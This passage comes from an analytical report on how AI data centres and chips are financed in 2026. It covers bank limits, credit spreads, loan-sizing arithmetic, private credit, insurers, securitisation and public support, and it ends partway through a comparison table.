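Money that a developer has already raised by selling shares is a reserve it keeps even if its share price falls, as with Anthropic's $81.3 billion. Money a developer still hopes to raise is much less dependable, because investors and lenders both base their decisions on how much they think customers will eventually pay for AI. Bad news about that revenue makes both more cautious.

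A fall in share prices can also reduce lending directly. Lenders often count on a borrower's ability to sell shares if a project runs over budget. At a lower price, the borrower has to give up more of the company for the same money. Had investors valued Anthropic at half as much, it would have had to give up about 11% of its shares, instead of 5%, to raise $81.3 billion. Investors in convertible notes also become less likely to convert them into shares, which leaves the company with more debt to repay. Shareholders who borrowed against their stakes may have to sell shares.

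In October, CoreWeave's shares and bonds fell together, and Mills reports that the AI cloud company Firmus shelved its listing. *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also put off its listing, probably until 2027. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's shares were in less demand than Anthropic's as early as June, so market conditions may not be the only reason for the delay.

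Anthropic's listing is good evidence that some companies can still sell shares in a weak market. Its shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, even as American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). But by November 24 they had fallen below the offer price of $83 (CP24, *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, 2026). On December 4 they rose 11% to close at $91.88 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026), so they had still been slightly below the offer price the day before.

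Swings like these matter little to a company that has just raised enough money for several years. A company that still has to sell shares to meet its commitments is more exposed, because a bad month could delay the sale and worry its landlords' lenders at the same time.

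## How tighter credit reduces what a project can borrow

A lender that grows cautious about AI can charge more, ask for more protection, lend a smaller share of a project's cost, or stop lending altogether. How much this hurts the project depends largely on how quickly the project must repay the loan and how much of the cost its owner can cover.

### Higher government yields

When government yields rise, every new borrower pays more, even if lenders trust it as much as before. Bonds sold earlier keep their old rate until they mature.

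According to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), higher energy prices have raised inflation, and major central banks have tightened policy in response. Inflation and worries about public finances have also pushed up long-term bond yields considerably.

Central-bank rates affect floating-rate borrowers first. Lenders have committed to CoreWeave's $8.5 billion chip loan, but about $4.5 billion of it has a floating rate. Once the company has drawn all of that portion, each extra percentage point adds about $45 million a year in interest, unless the company has hedged. Long-term yields matter more to developers who have not yet fixed the rate on a building loan.

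### Wider spreads

The spread on ten-year hyperscaler bonds widened by about 50 basis points between the start of 2026 and early November, according to a Bank of America analyst quoted in Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). Spreads for high-quality industrial companies with no tie to AI widened by about 20 basis points. An extra 50 basis points adds $50 million a year to the interest on a $10 billion bond, and few hyperscalers would cancel a data centre over that amount.

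The Federal Reserve's November report found that investment-grade spreads as a whole had changed little since its previous edition, while high-yield spreads had widened slightly. The periods differ, but investors seem to be demanding higher spreads from the hyperscalers in particular. Similarly, the BIS reported in March that the cost of default insurance had risen most for the hyperscalers with lower ratings. It attributed the rise to the volume of new debt and doubts about what the projects would earn.

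Borrowers rated just above high yield have the most to lose. S&P cut Oracle's rating in July, leaving it one step above high yield. Another cut would raise Oracle's spread and drive away many buyers of its debt. Developers who borrow against an Oracle lease could lose some of their lenders too.

### What a higher rate does to the payments

For a loan repaid in equal yearly instalments, the payment is:

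payment = P·r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

P is the amount borrowed, r is the yearly interest rate and n is the number of payments. The table compares two illustrative $1 billion loans, one at 5.75% and one at 8.5%. These are the rates on Anthropic's June chip debt with and without Broadcom's backstop.

| | Yearly payment at 5.75% | Yearly payment at 8.5% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, repaid over 5 years | $236 million | $254 million | about 8% |
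| Building, repaid over 20 years | $85 million | $106 million | about 24% |

The two increases are nearly the same in dollars, $18 million and $20 million. But the chip borrower has to repay the $1 billion so fast that, at the lower rate, interest makes up only 15% of its total payments, compared with 41% for the building. A higher rate therefore matters much more to a developer than to a vehicle that buys chips.

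### Stricter terms

A lender can use the same formula in reverse to decide how much to lend. It starts with the income it expects, divides by the debt-service coverage it wants, and works out how large a loan the result could repay:

loan = (income ÷ coverage) × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

Suppose an SPV will receive $10 billion of lease income a year for five years and has no costs other than debt payments. With coverage of 1.3, it can pay at most $7.7 billion a year on its debt, enough to repay a loan of $32.6 billion at 5.75%. These inputs are illustrative. Each row of the table changes one input from this first case, except the last, which changes two.

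| Case | Largest loan | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 5.75%, coverage of 1.3, five years | $32.6 billion | |
| Rate of 8.5% | $30.3 billion | −7% |
| Repayment within four years | $26.8 billion | −18% |
| Coverage of 1.6 | $26.5 billion | −19% |
| Lender counts only the first three years of rent | $20.7 billion | −37% |
| Rate of 8.5% and coverage of 1.6 | $24.6 billion | −25% |

For chips, then, the terms and quantity of credit matter more than the interest rate. The rate would have to rise to nearly 14% to cut the loan as much as the change in required coverage does. On a twenty-year building loan, raising the rate from 5.75% to 8.5% cuts the loan by 19%, as does raising required coverage from 1.3 to 1.6.

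Coverage of 1.6 would be severe by recent standards. CoreWeave's March loan requires at least 1.15 and its May loan, for weaker customers, 1.35. If lenders had sized both loans at exactly those minimums, the stricter ratio would have cut the amount by 15%. The May loan's extra 2.25 percentage points of interest would have cut a five-year loan by about 6%, starting from 7%. (In practice lenders usually size a loan with some room above the minimum.)

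However, interest is money the borrower loses, whereas the extra income that a stricter coverage ratio requires goes to the SPV's owner after the debt payments. With coverage of 1.6, the owner has to put in another $6.1 billion at the start but keeps $3.75 billion a year instead of $2.3 billion. An owner with plenty of cash might not mind this, but needing another $6.1 billion can stop the project if the owner doesn't have it.

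A customer that badly wants the chips can also offset a higher rate by paying more rent. In the example, about $760 million more a year would restore the full $32.6 billion loan at 8.5%. If lenders instead kept the old rate but required coverage of 1.6, restoring the loan would take an extra $2.3 billion a year.

The row that counts only three years of rent applies to a customer who could leave after the third year. Reuters reports that lenders are now examining clauses that let customers leave early, along with service obligations and operating deadlines, and testing whether the cash flow would survive an economic downturn. A lender that gives less weight to part of the contract reduces the income in the formula, even if the stated coverage ratio stays the same.

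Reserves have a similar effect. In the example, a reserve of three months' debt payments ties up $1.9 billion. If the lender asks for six months, the reserve ties up another $1.9 billion, nearly as much as the SPV loses when the rate rises to 8.5%.

Stricter terms mostly apply to new loans, since a lender can't rewrite a signed contract alone. But a borrower may later fail to meet the conditions in an older contract. Chicago Booth expects trouble in project finance when a tenant's credit weakens, a borrower breaches a loan condition, or a loan comes due and needs replacing. A borrower that misses a condition for its next drawing may also lose access to money it has not yet drawn. Projects with short or cancellable contracts and projects whose sites are running late are therefore likely to suffer first.

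### A smaller share of the cost

Lenders also limit a loan to a share of the equipment's cost (loan-to-cost) or value (loan-to-value). The borrower gets the lower of this limit and the amount the lease payments can repay.

If the chips in the example cost $36 billion, a lender that covers 90% will lend $32.4 billion, almost exactly what the lease supports. The owner has to put in $3.6 billion. A lender that covers 70%, as in CoreWeave's newest facility, will lend $25.2 billion, and the owner's share triples to $10.8 billion. If the owner still has only $3.6 billion, it has to buy fewer chips:

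| Share of the cost that lenders cover | Chips that $3.6 billion of the owner's money can buy |
|---|---|
| 90% | $36 billion |
| 80% | $18 billion |
| 70% | $12 billion |
| 60% | $9 billion |

At Epoch AI's figure of about $30 billion of IT hardware per gigawatt, the drop from 90% to 70% shrinks the project from 1.2 gigawatts to 0.4. No plausible change in the interest rate would shrink it nearly as much. The table assumes that each smaller project would still have a customer and earn enough rent to repay its loan.

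A hyperscaler can fill the gap with its own cash, but a neocloud has to sell shares or unsecured bonds. CoreWeave's shares had fallen 35% in 2026 by the time of Reuters' November report, so the company would have had to issue 54% more shares than at the start of the year to raise the same sum.

When lenders cut the share of an asset's value that they will lend, this can also affect existing loans. According to Chicago Booth, loans secured on stocks respond fastest to a market fall, because their loan-to-value tests can quickly force the borrower to add collateral or repay. Loans secured on other assets respond when lenders revalue the collateral or cut the share they will lend against it. CoreWeave's tests based on depreciated cost don't respond to market prices in this way.

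### Lenders with no room left

Like bond funds, banks limit how much they lend to one company and to one industry. American law generally stops a national bank from lending more than 15% of its capital to a single borrower. The bank can lend another 10% if assets such as traded securities back the extra loan, but chips don't qualify as backing. Most banks set stricter limits of their own.

A backstop makes a loan safer, but it may not help here, because a prudent bank counts the loan against its limit for the guarantor. Ten data centres backed by Google can use up a bank's limit for Google, even if each loan would be sound by itself. Reuters reports that some lenders have become reluctant to finance even deals with support from Google or Anthropic, and this may be part of the reason. Chris Poggi, a finance lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told Reuters that lenders' "books have become full" and that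 they were asking whether they had lent as much as they would this year. If the limit is a yearly budget, a borrower might only have to wait until January, but a limit tied to the bank's capital lasts longer.

Repayments also free up room for new lending, and they do so faster on chip loans than on building loans. With equal yearly payments at 5.75%, a borrower repays 18% of a five-year loan in the first year, but less than 3% of a twenty-year loan. A bank that has reached its lending limit with building loans could therefore stay there for years. Meanwhile, demand for credit keeps growing. Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, up from its estimate of $250 billion for 2026.

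It is hard to say how close the banks are to their limits. Three published figures each measure something different:

| Figure | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, November 2026 | close to $1 trillion | Exposure of the largest American bank groups to big technology companies, data-centre developers, AI-related SPVs, private credit vehicles and utilities |
| Chicago Fed, late 2025 | about $450 billion, of which $150 billion drawn | Commitments on business loans to software, energy and semiconductor companies by banks with at least $100 billion of assets |
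| JPMorgan, end of September 2026 | $29 billion | Outstanding loans on a group of income-producing properties that includes data centres |

The Federal Reserve's figure includes lending that has little to do with AI, since utilities and technology companies borrow for many reasons. It also combines many banks, so it doesn't show which ones have reached their lending limits. EconoTimes reports that the Federal Reserve covers these exposures in its annual stress test and considers the banking system sound. So banks are probably turning down AI loans because of their own limits on the sector, rather than because they lack capital overall.

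The Chicago Fed's *Tail Risk for Banks Posed by Investments in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a narrower definition, though it too includes companies in those industries that have nothing to do with AI. It compares the loans with tier 1 capital, the core capital that absorbs a bank's losses. At large banks, drawn loans averaged 9% of tier 1 capital, and total commitments, which include undrawn credit, averaged about 25%. Companies tend to draw on their credit lines before they get into trouble, so in a crisis a bank's outstanding loans to these companies could nearly triple without it agreeing to any new ones. A careful bank therefore counts undrawn commitments against its limit from the start, which leaves less for new projects even while credit is easy.

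JPMorgan's $29 billion is an upper limit for its data-centre property loans and probably well above the true figure, because the category includes other kinds of property. The figure excludes the bank's direct loans to technology companies. The category has grown from 8% to 12% of the bank's commercial property loans in three years and is now second only to apartment buildings, according to Reuters. By comparison, the June deal for Anthropic's chips alone came to $34.5 billion, and even the largest banks can fund only part of a deal that size.

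Some of the exposure is indirect. Private credit funds borrow from banks, so they can lend less when banks cut that credit. The BIS notes that banks also provide funding lines to the vehicles that own data centres. At the Federal Reserve's October meeting, several policymakers worried that supervisors' data may not fully capture such links, according to International Business Times' *Fed Officials Say Supervisors May be Missing Banks' AI Lending Risks* (2026). Banks' commitments to other financial firms passed $2.8 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, but that total covers lending for every purpose and doesn't measure how much reaches AI. The ECB says European banks have little direct exposure to a fall in AI assets but strong links with other lenders that are directly exposed.

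### Loans that banks cannot sell

When banks arrange a large loan, they usually promise the whole amount and plan to sell most of it to funds and other banks within a few months, which makes room for the next loan.

Suppose a bank has room for $10 billion of loans. Ignoring repayments, if it sells 90% of what it lends each quarter and lends out the freed-up room again, it can make about $34 billion of loans in a year. If it can sell only half, it can make about $19 billion, and if it can sell none, $10 billion. Its capital and official limits are the same in all three cases.

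The bank can cut the loan's price to try to attract buyers. Banks have offered parts of an $18 billion loan for an Oracle data centre at 89–91 cents on the dollar, according to 高 in *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*. At 90 cents, a bank loses $100 million on each $1 billion it sells, which would usually be several times its fee for arranging the loan. If it expects the borrower to repay in full, it has good reason to keep the loan and make fewer new ones.

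When banks can't sell a loan to investors, the borrower often doesn't suffer at first, because the banks have already promised the money. The contract may let them raise the rate or tighten the terms within set limits to attract buyers, but the banks bear any loss beyond those limits. The next borrower is worse off, even if its project is better, because the same banks may have no room for another loan or may lend only after investors have agreed to buy it.

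Banks also plan to replace some construction loans with bonds. *Bankernas AI-larm* (Colliander, 2026) describes such a plan for $15 billion of debt on a Google-backed data centre in Texas. This approach depends on investors being willing to buy the bonds, perhaps a year or more after the loan was agreed. Other banks are selling loans to reduce their risk. ING and Société Générale were looking for buyers for up to $800 million of data-centre debt in November, according to *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (星島日報, 2026).

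### Why a lender may refuse at any rate

Exposure limits can lead a bank to turn down a loan it would like to make. Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss argued in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (1981) that a lender may also not want to make a loan, even at a higher rate, because it can't tell safe borrowers from risky ones.

In an invented example, each borrower needs $100. Half have a safe project that always returns $112. The other half have a risky one that has an 85% chance of returning $120 and otherwise returns nothing. At an interest rate of 11%, everyone borrows, and the lender gets back an average of $102.70 per loan. At 15%, the safe borrowers would lose money, so they leave. The risky ones stay because they repay only if they succeed, and the lender's average falls to $97.75. Even at 19%, it would be only $101.15. The lender therefore does best by charging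 between 11% and 12% and turning away anyone it doesn't have the money for, even if they offer to pay a higher rate.

Stiglitz and Weiss add that a higher interest rate can change what a borrower does with the money. If an owner keeps the profit from a gamble but can walk away from the losses, a larger debt gives them more reason to gamble.

Neither effect is strong in a typical chip loan. The lender knows which chips the SPV will buy, who will rent them and for how much, and the SPV can't spend the money on something riskier. If the customer is a hyperscaler, little information is hidden from the lender. The theory fits unsecured loans to neoclouds and AI developers better, since lenders can't easily judge how much revenue those companies will have in four years. Circular financing also makes underlying demand hard to gauge, as the ECB warns.

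If lenders refuse a loan because they worry about hidden risks, a signed contract or a guarantee can change their minds, but if they have reached a lending limit, the borrower needs a different lender.

### When falling asset prices cut lending

Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and John Moore's *Credit Cycles* (1997) concerns collateral. In their model, farmers borrow against land and also need the land to produce. Lenders can't force a farmer to work, so they lend only what they could recover by selling the land next year:

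debt × (1 + r) ≤ next year's price × amount of land

After a bad harvest, farmers have less money of their own and buy less land. The price of land falls, which makes the land they already own worth less as collateral, so they can borrow less and have to cut back again. The price falls further today because lenders and farmers expect low prices in later years. A small shock can therefore cause a large fall in production.

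Chips, like land, are both the collateral and the asset that earns the money, but they don't keep their value as land does. The table applies the borrowing rule to $100 of land and $100 of chips, at an interest rate of 5.75% and with the same 30% yearly loss in chip prices as the earlier loan example. All inputs are illustrative.

| | Land with a steady price | Chips that lose 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
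| Largest loan | $95 | $66 |
| Owner's share | $5 | $34 |
| Owner's share if next year's expected price is 10% lower | $15 | $40 |
| Drop in how much the owner can buy with the same money | 63% | 16% |

The fast loss of value already forces the owner of the chips to put in a third of the price, so bad news about resale prices makes much less difference. It acts more like a constant drag on borrowing than like a spiral. (The calculation keeps today's purchase price fixed. In the full model that price falls too, which makes new purchases cheaper but hurts those who already own the asset.)

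Actual chip loans often cover up to 90% of the cost, far more than the $66 in the table, because lenders rely more on a customer's contract than on the chips' resale value. This weakens the feedback further while the contract lasts, because a fall in the price of used chips doesn't reduce the rent the customer has agreed to pay, and the borrower repays part of the loan every year. The feedback returns when the loan outlasts the contract, as with CoreWeave's August loan, or when customers fail to pay. It can also affect the next project, because cheaper chips mean lower rents in new contracts.

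The model fits other parts of AI finance better. Land with a large power connection is scarce and lasts for decades. Shares do not depreciate at a fixed rate, and their price changes daily, so a loan like SoftBank's against its stake in Arm comes closest to the spiral that Kiyotaki and Moore describe.

### Why weaker borrowers lose credit first

Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist set out their theory of the financial accelerator, which centres on the borrower's own wealth, in *The Financial Accelerator and the Flight to Quality* (1996) and built a full model of it in 1999. A lender has to spend money to find out what a failed borrower can pay. A borrower with less of its own money in a project is more likely to fail, so the lender charges it a larger premium to cover that cost.

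In a downturn, profits and share prices fall, which reduces borrowers' wealth. The premium then rises, companies invest less, and the drop in investment lowers profits and asset prices further. In the 1999 model, a change in monetary policy moved investment nearly twice as much with this mechanism as without it.

The 1996 paper adds that lenders shift towards safer borrowers in a downturn, so companies with little wealth lose more than their share of credit. This describes AI lending in late 2026 well. Reuters reports that lenders have pulled back most from neoclouds and independent data-centre operators, while hyperscalers have mostly just paid somewhat more to borrow. This theory fits best of the three, but its prediction is also the easiest to satisfy, since lenders would avoid the weakest borrowers first under almost any theory.

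When a borrower has a signed contract, the premium depends partly on the customer's wealth, as with CoreWeave's investment-grade loan in March. The neocloud's own wealth still matters for the part of the cost that the loan doesn't cover, and that part grows when lenders lend a smaller share.

A contract gives less protection if the customer is an AI developer, because the developer's wealth depends on the same hopes for AI as that of everyone else in the chain. In Chicago Booth's severe scenario, AI-linked shares lose $10–14 trillion. After such a fall, a developer that had counted on selling shares would be slower to sign new contracts, and the next special-purpose vehicle (SPV) would have less income to borrow against.

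## Other sources of money when lenders withdraw

A developer that can't get a bank loan or sell bonds can still try private credit funds, insurers, securitisation, governments and its suppliers. In mid-2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that data centres would need $2.9 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2028, about half of it from outside the hyperscalers' cash flow. The Financial Stability Board's *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) gives private credit's share as $800 billion. Morgan Stanley expected another $200 billion from corporate debt and $150 billion from securitisation, according to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?* That leaves about $350 billion for private equity, venture capital and sovereign funds. Hyperscalers sold about $229 billion of bonds in the first eleven months of 2026, already more than the corporate debt forecast for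 all four years, and the other forecasts could be just as far off.

### Where private credit funds get their money

A private credit fund collects money from pension funds, insurers and wealthy people, lends it to companies, and usually keeps the loans until the borrowers repay them. American funds of this kind held about $1.9 trillion of assets at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *US private credit vehicles grow to $1.9 trillion in assets, Fed says* (2026). The figure covers lending to every industry and leaves out loans that insurers and banks hold directly. The main types differ in how easily investors can leave and how much the funds borrow:

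| Type of fund | When investors can withdraw | Debt per dollar of equity |
|---|---|---|
| Private debt fund | Generally not until the fund winds up | about 25 cents |
| Business development company | Varies; many unlisted ones buy back a few percent of their shares each quarter | about $1 |
| Interval fund | At set intervals, up to a limit | about 5 cents |
| Tender offer fund | When the manager chooses | about 5 cents |

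*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) estimates that private credit funds had more than $200 billion of loans outstanding to AI-related companies at the start of the year, and that the total could reach $300–600 billion by 2030. At Epoch AI's price of $44 billion per gigawatt, the extra $100–400 billion would pay for about two to nine gigawatts of computing capacity. Some of the money will pay for other things, because the estimate also includes loans to data and cloud companies.

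The share of new private credit lending that goes to AI is uncertain. The Financial Stability Board cites 34% of private credit deals in 2025, while Aldasoro and colleagues put AI's share of new direct loans at about 4%. The higher figure probably includes financing for data-centre vehicles that the lower one omits.

Private credit typically costs 150–200 basis points more than a bank construction loan, according to White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*. On $10 billion of debt, that is $150–200 million a year. A rate increase from 5.75% to 7.5% reduces the amount of debt the same rent can support by about 13% for a 20-year building loan and about 5% for a five-year chip loan. But Fu, Tipping and Boyer (2026) report in *Debt options proliferate as lenders back data centres* that some private lenders charge less than banks, because they cover several stages of a project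 at one combined rate and may give more weight to a strong tenant.

Private credit lenders can also act quickly, since they negotiate directly with the borrower and don't need to find buyers for the loan. In 2020 their lending held steady while sales of high-yield bonds and leveraged loans (bank-arranged loans to companies that already have a lot of debt) fell sharply. However, governments were supporting the whole economy at the time, and private credit has never been through a long downturn at its present size.

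A fund whose investors can't withdraw their money still has that money when markets fall. Partly for this reason, *Private Credit, Balance Sheets and Financial Stability* (Matvos, Piskorski and Seru, 2026) concludes that private credit funds don't currently have the kind of balance sheet that has made banks fragile. But the funds also borrow from banks. The Financial Stability Board found about $220 billion of bank credit lines to private credit funds, and commercial data suggest the total could be more than twice that. In the United States, five banks provide 63% of the bank credit committed to business development companies. If those banks cut back, many of these companies would have less to lend.

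### Why some funds limit withdrawals

Kilgour (2026) explains in *Private credit is making big promises but can it keep them?* that investors in some funds can ask for their money back every few months, even though the funds' loans take years to be repaid. These funds usually promise to buy back only about 5% of their value each quarter. If investors together ask for more, each gets part of what they requested and has to apply again for the rest.

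Without a limit on withdrawals, investors who doubt a fund's valuations have a reason to leave first. Suppose a fund reports that its loans are worth $100 million when they are worth $90 million. If investors who own 40% of the fund leave at the reported value, they take $40 million. Those who stay have $50 million of loans that the fund reports as $60 million, so their loss grows from 10% to 17%. If withdrawals were capped at 5% of the fund per quarter, their loss would be 10.5% after one quarter.

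The cap on withdrawals protects the investors who stay, but it does little for new borrowers. Private credit loans run for a little under five years on average, so a fund whose loans come due evenly gets back about 5% of its money each quarter. If it pays out 5% to departing investors, doesn't borrow and attracts no new investors, it has almost nothing left to lend.

Some very large funds were close to this position in the third quarter of 2026. According to HedgeCo.Net's *A Five Percent Cap Is Not an Exit* (2026), investors asked to withdraw about 10% of Blackstone's flagship private credit fund and about 16% of Cliffwater's, and both funds paid out 5%.

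AI is one cause of the withdrawals from private credit funds. The Congressional Research Service's *Private Credit Funds Redemption Restrictions* (2026) puts private credit's loans to software-as-a-service companies at around $500 billion, and links the first wave of redemption requests to AI coding tools that had reduced those companies' revenue. Better AI models can therefore weaken some of the lenders that AI developers need to finance new data centres.

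Most of the money that investors can withdraw comes from wealthy individuals. With Intelligence's *Private Credit Outlook 2026* counted $644 billion in private credit funds with no fixed end date in June 2025, of which institutional funds held about $120 billion. Traditional private debt funds are more dependable once they have raised their money, though they may struggle to raise the next fund in a bad market. Fundraising has recently shifted in data centres' favour. Squire Patton Boggs (2026) report that ordinary corporate lending fell from 58% of new private credit money in 2024 to about 31% by early 2026, as infrastructure, property and other asset-backed strategies gained share.

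### Why insurers like long leases

Life insurers get much of their money from annuities, which customers buy with a lump sum in return for an income for years or for life. Customers who withdraw early usually pay a penalty, so insurers can hold debt that they couldn't sell quickly. American insurers held $807 billion of illiquid private bonds in 2025, according to *US annuity boom fuels private credit surge that worries regulators* (Rosanes, 2026). Like the total for private credit funds, this figure covers all industries.

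An insurer that owes fixed payments into the 2040s wants debt that will pay fixed interest for about as long. The Hyperion bonds, for example, mature in 2049, according to Bisnow's *Wall Street Is Funding The AI Build-Out With Bonds*. Insurers also have to hold more capital against riskier debt, which is one reason they often look for ratings around single A, as Fu and colleagues report. As with CoreWeave's March loan, a strong tenant on a 15-year lease can get a developer with weak credit that rating. Many of these leases are triple-net, meaning the tenant pays property taxes, building insurance and maintenance, so almost all of the rent is available to repay the debt.

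Insurers can lend at lower rates than private credit funds. Athene, for example, accepted 5.75% on Anthropic's Broadcom-backed chip debt. But insurers are of little help to a project that has lost its guarantor.

New rules could also reduce what insurers lend. Rodriguez (2026), in *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*, reports that American insurance regulators plan new checks on ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance. To use invented percentages, an insurer with $300 million of spare capital that must hold 1% against a type of bond can buy $30 billion of it. If regulators decide that the private ratings were too generous and raise the charge to 3%, the insurer can buy only $10 billion. Regulators could make such a change whether or not other lenders are cautious at the time.

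Banks are also asking insurers to take on their risk. In October, Barclays was looking to buy default protection on more than $10 billion of AI infrastructure debt (Duarte and Shaw, 2026, *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt*). This could let Barclays make new loans, but the insurers that sell the protection will have less room for other AI debt. These insurers may not be the ones that buy data-centre bonds, since selling credit protection and selling annuities are different businesses.

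### How securitisation works

In a securitisation, an SPV takes ownership of a group of data centres and their leases, then sells bonds that it repays from the rent. It divides the bonds into slices. In this invented example, the SPV has sold $1 billion of senior bonds at 5.5% and $300 million of junior bonds at 8%. The table shows who gets the yearly rent after operating costs, in millions of dollars:

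| Rent after costs | Senior investors | Junior investors | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 55 | 24 | 41 |
| 96, after a fifth of the rent is lost | 55 | 24 | 17 |
| 60, after half is lost | 55 | 5 | 0 |

Pooling data centres helps if the tenants are unlikely to leave at the same time. In February 2026 DataBank, a data-centre operator, sold $665 million of notes backed by 36 data centres with 1,750 customers, according to Bisnow. Losing any one customer could not do much damage. Compass, another operator, got the first AAA rating for a securitisation of this kind with only six properties, leased mostly to hyperscalers. Its investors rely more on the strength of the tenants and their leases than on the number of tenants.

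American deals often use commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS), which are bonds repaid from the payments on property loans. Most data-centre CMBS depend on one large loan to one borrower, usually for a single site, according to the Chinese finance site JRJ (2026). These deals still divide the debt into slices, but they give investors very little of the protection that comes from pooling many loans. Investors may also find the site hard to value, because demand comes from a few hyperscalers and tenants often insist on confidential lease terms.

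The volumes are still small:

| What the figure counts | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 27 data-centre securitisations, from World Finance | 2025 | $13.3 billion |
| Data-centre CMBS, from JRJ | Early 2025 to September 2026 | about $17 billion |
| All CMBS, as a forecast, from Coen (2026), in *Trepp's Stephen Buschbom and Andy Boettcher On a Busy 2026 for CMBS* | 2026 | more than $140 billion |

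The first two figures may overlap, so adding them could double-count some of the money. Epoch AI puts the cost of everything except IT hardware at $14 billion per gigawatt, so $17 billion of CMBS equals that cost for about 1.2 gigawatts. A year's sales across the whole CMBS market, including bonds backed by offices, hotels and shopping centres, would pay for only about three gigawatts with chips included.

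Securitisation mostly comes too late to start a project, because investors want a finished building with a tenant. It can still help new projects indirectly by repaying construction loans, which frees banks to lend again. If bond investors withdraw, those loans stay with the banks. In November 2026, the market was still open to owners of buildings with strong tenants. *Blue Owl Preps $513M CMBS Data Center Deal* (Coen, 2026) reports that Blue Owl was preparing a deal for a new Virginia site leased to Amazon.

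### Chips and computing contracts

The same method could work for chips, using customers' payments for computing instead of rent. At the start of 2026, World Finance knew of no high-profile deal of this kind, though some bankers had reportedly seen smaller ones. Private lenders make similar loans one at a time. Trinity Capital, for example, lends against chips and multi-year customer contracts, and the borrower repays the whole loan in instalments.

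Chips are harder to securitise than buildings. Data-centre bonds often repay little of the principal at first, because the owner expects to sell new bonds when the old ones come due. Investors in chip bonds would need their money back within a few years, before newer chips made the old ones much less valuable. A pool of computing contracts also wouldn't spread risk very well, since a few hyperscalers and AI developers account for most of the large contracts.

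### Sovereign wealth funds

Sovereign wealth funds invest a country's savings, often from oil and gas, and can wait many years for a return. They mostly buy shares, which suits a project whose lenders have started to ask the owner to cover more of the cost. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investor, is a partner in Stargate. Singapore's GIC co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round with Coatue in February 2026. In October 2025, a group that included MGX, BlackRock and Nvidia agreed to buy the developer Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion, with support from funds in Kuwait and Singapore. The price of such an acquisition can overstate how much the funds add, because most of it goes to the previous owners and not to new buildings.

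Public pension funds also lend. Fu and colleagues report that Canada's CPP Investments put C$225 million into a construction loan for an Ontario data centre in 2025. That is a small amount compared with the cost of a gigawatt site.

A state investment fund may want data centres or access to chips at home as well as shares. The United Arab Emirates, for example, agreed in 2025 to help finance American data centres at least as large as the ones American companies help it build. State funds are fairly independent of bond markets, but one that already owns shares in several AI companies would also lose money in a crash, and the government might need the fund's remaining money for its budget.

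### Tax relief and public loans

The American tax law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year. A company that buys $30 billion of IT hardware, roughly a gigawatt's worth, would save $6.3 billion in tax at a 21% rate. Under the ordinary five-year schedule, it would get only about $1.3 billion of that in the first year, so the law gives it $5 billion of cash sooner. A company needs enough taxable profit to use the deduction, so the relief is much more useful to Alphabet than to a neocloud with losses.

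More than 30 American states have also offered sales-tax exemptions for data-centre equipment. An exemption from a 6% tax saves $1.8 billion on the same hardware, and the tax never has to be paid later. Neither kind of relief depends on lenders' willingness to lend, but both only reduce a project's cost, and the rest still has to be financed.

Federal loans have so far helped more with power than with data centers. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's output. Government loans can be cheap, but the application and review take time, so they are a poor replacement for a bank loan withdrawn a month before construction.

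### The dispute over a federal backstop

On November 5, 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" could help finance AI chips. She said a guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing and let lenders finance a larger share of the chips' price. Within hours she withdrew the remark, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point.

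David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI, since other companies would replace any that failed. Sam Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories, which he considered a separate matter. A few days before Friar spoke, however, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres, which would use public money to make its capacity cheaper.

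Friar's economic point was sound. An owner with limited cash can buy far more chips when lenders cover more of the cost, and few private companies can guarantee debt on that scale. Supporters of public help also argue that AI capacity matters for national security and that a guarantee costs nothing unless the borrower defaults.

If governments guaranteed AI companies' debt, the public would lose most when the companies did badly, while shareholders would keep the gains if they did well. A guarantee would also encourage companies to borrow more and lenders to check less carefully. Altman suggested that governments could instead build and own computing capacity. The public would still lose money if chips fell in value, but it would own the capacity.

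### When suppliers and hyperscalers step in

Nvidia and Broadcom already support their customers' borrowing in return for sales, and sometimes for interest or a share of the income. Chip makers can usually act quickly because they already know the customer and the product. A hyperscaler provides support to get computing capacity or to sell its own, and may also receive rights to shares, as Google did from TeraWulf. White & Case reports that in joint ventures with private lenders, hyperscalers usually bear the risk of construction delays and cost overruns.

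Suppliers' willingness to provide financing depends on why other lenders withdrew. If banks have only reached their lending limits, a supplier may still see strong demand and make up the shortfall. If lenders doubt that customers will pay for so much AI, the supplier has less reason to help and will soon have less cash to do so.

Google should be better able than Nvidia or Broadcom to keep its promises in that case, because it still earns a great deal from advertising, while the chip makers depend more on data-centre spending.

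### Which sources fail together

The table compares two cases. In the first, banks and bond funds have reached their limits on AI debt, but demand for AI stays strong. In the second, investors expect much less demand. The entries are judgements based on where each source gets its money.

| Source | Lenders are full, demand is strong | Expected demand falls |
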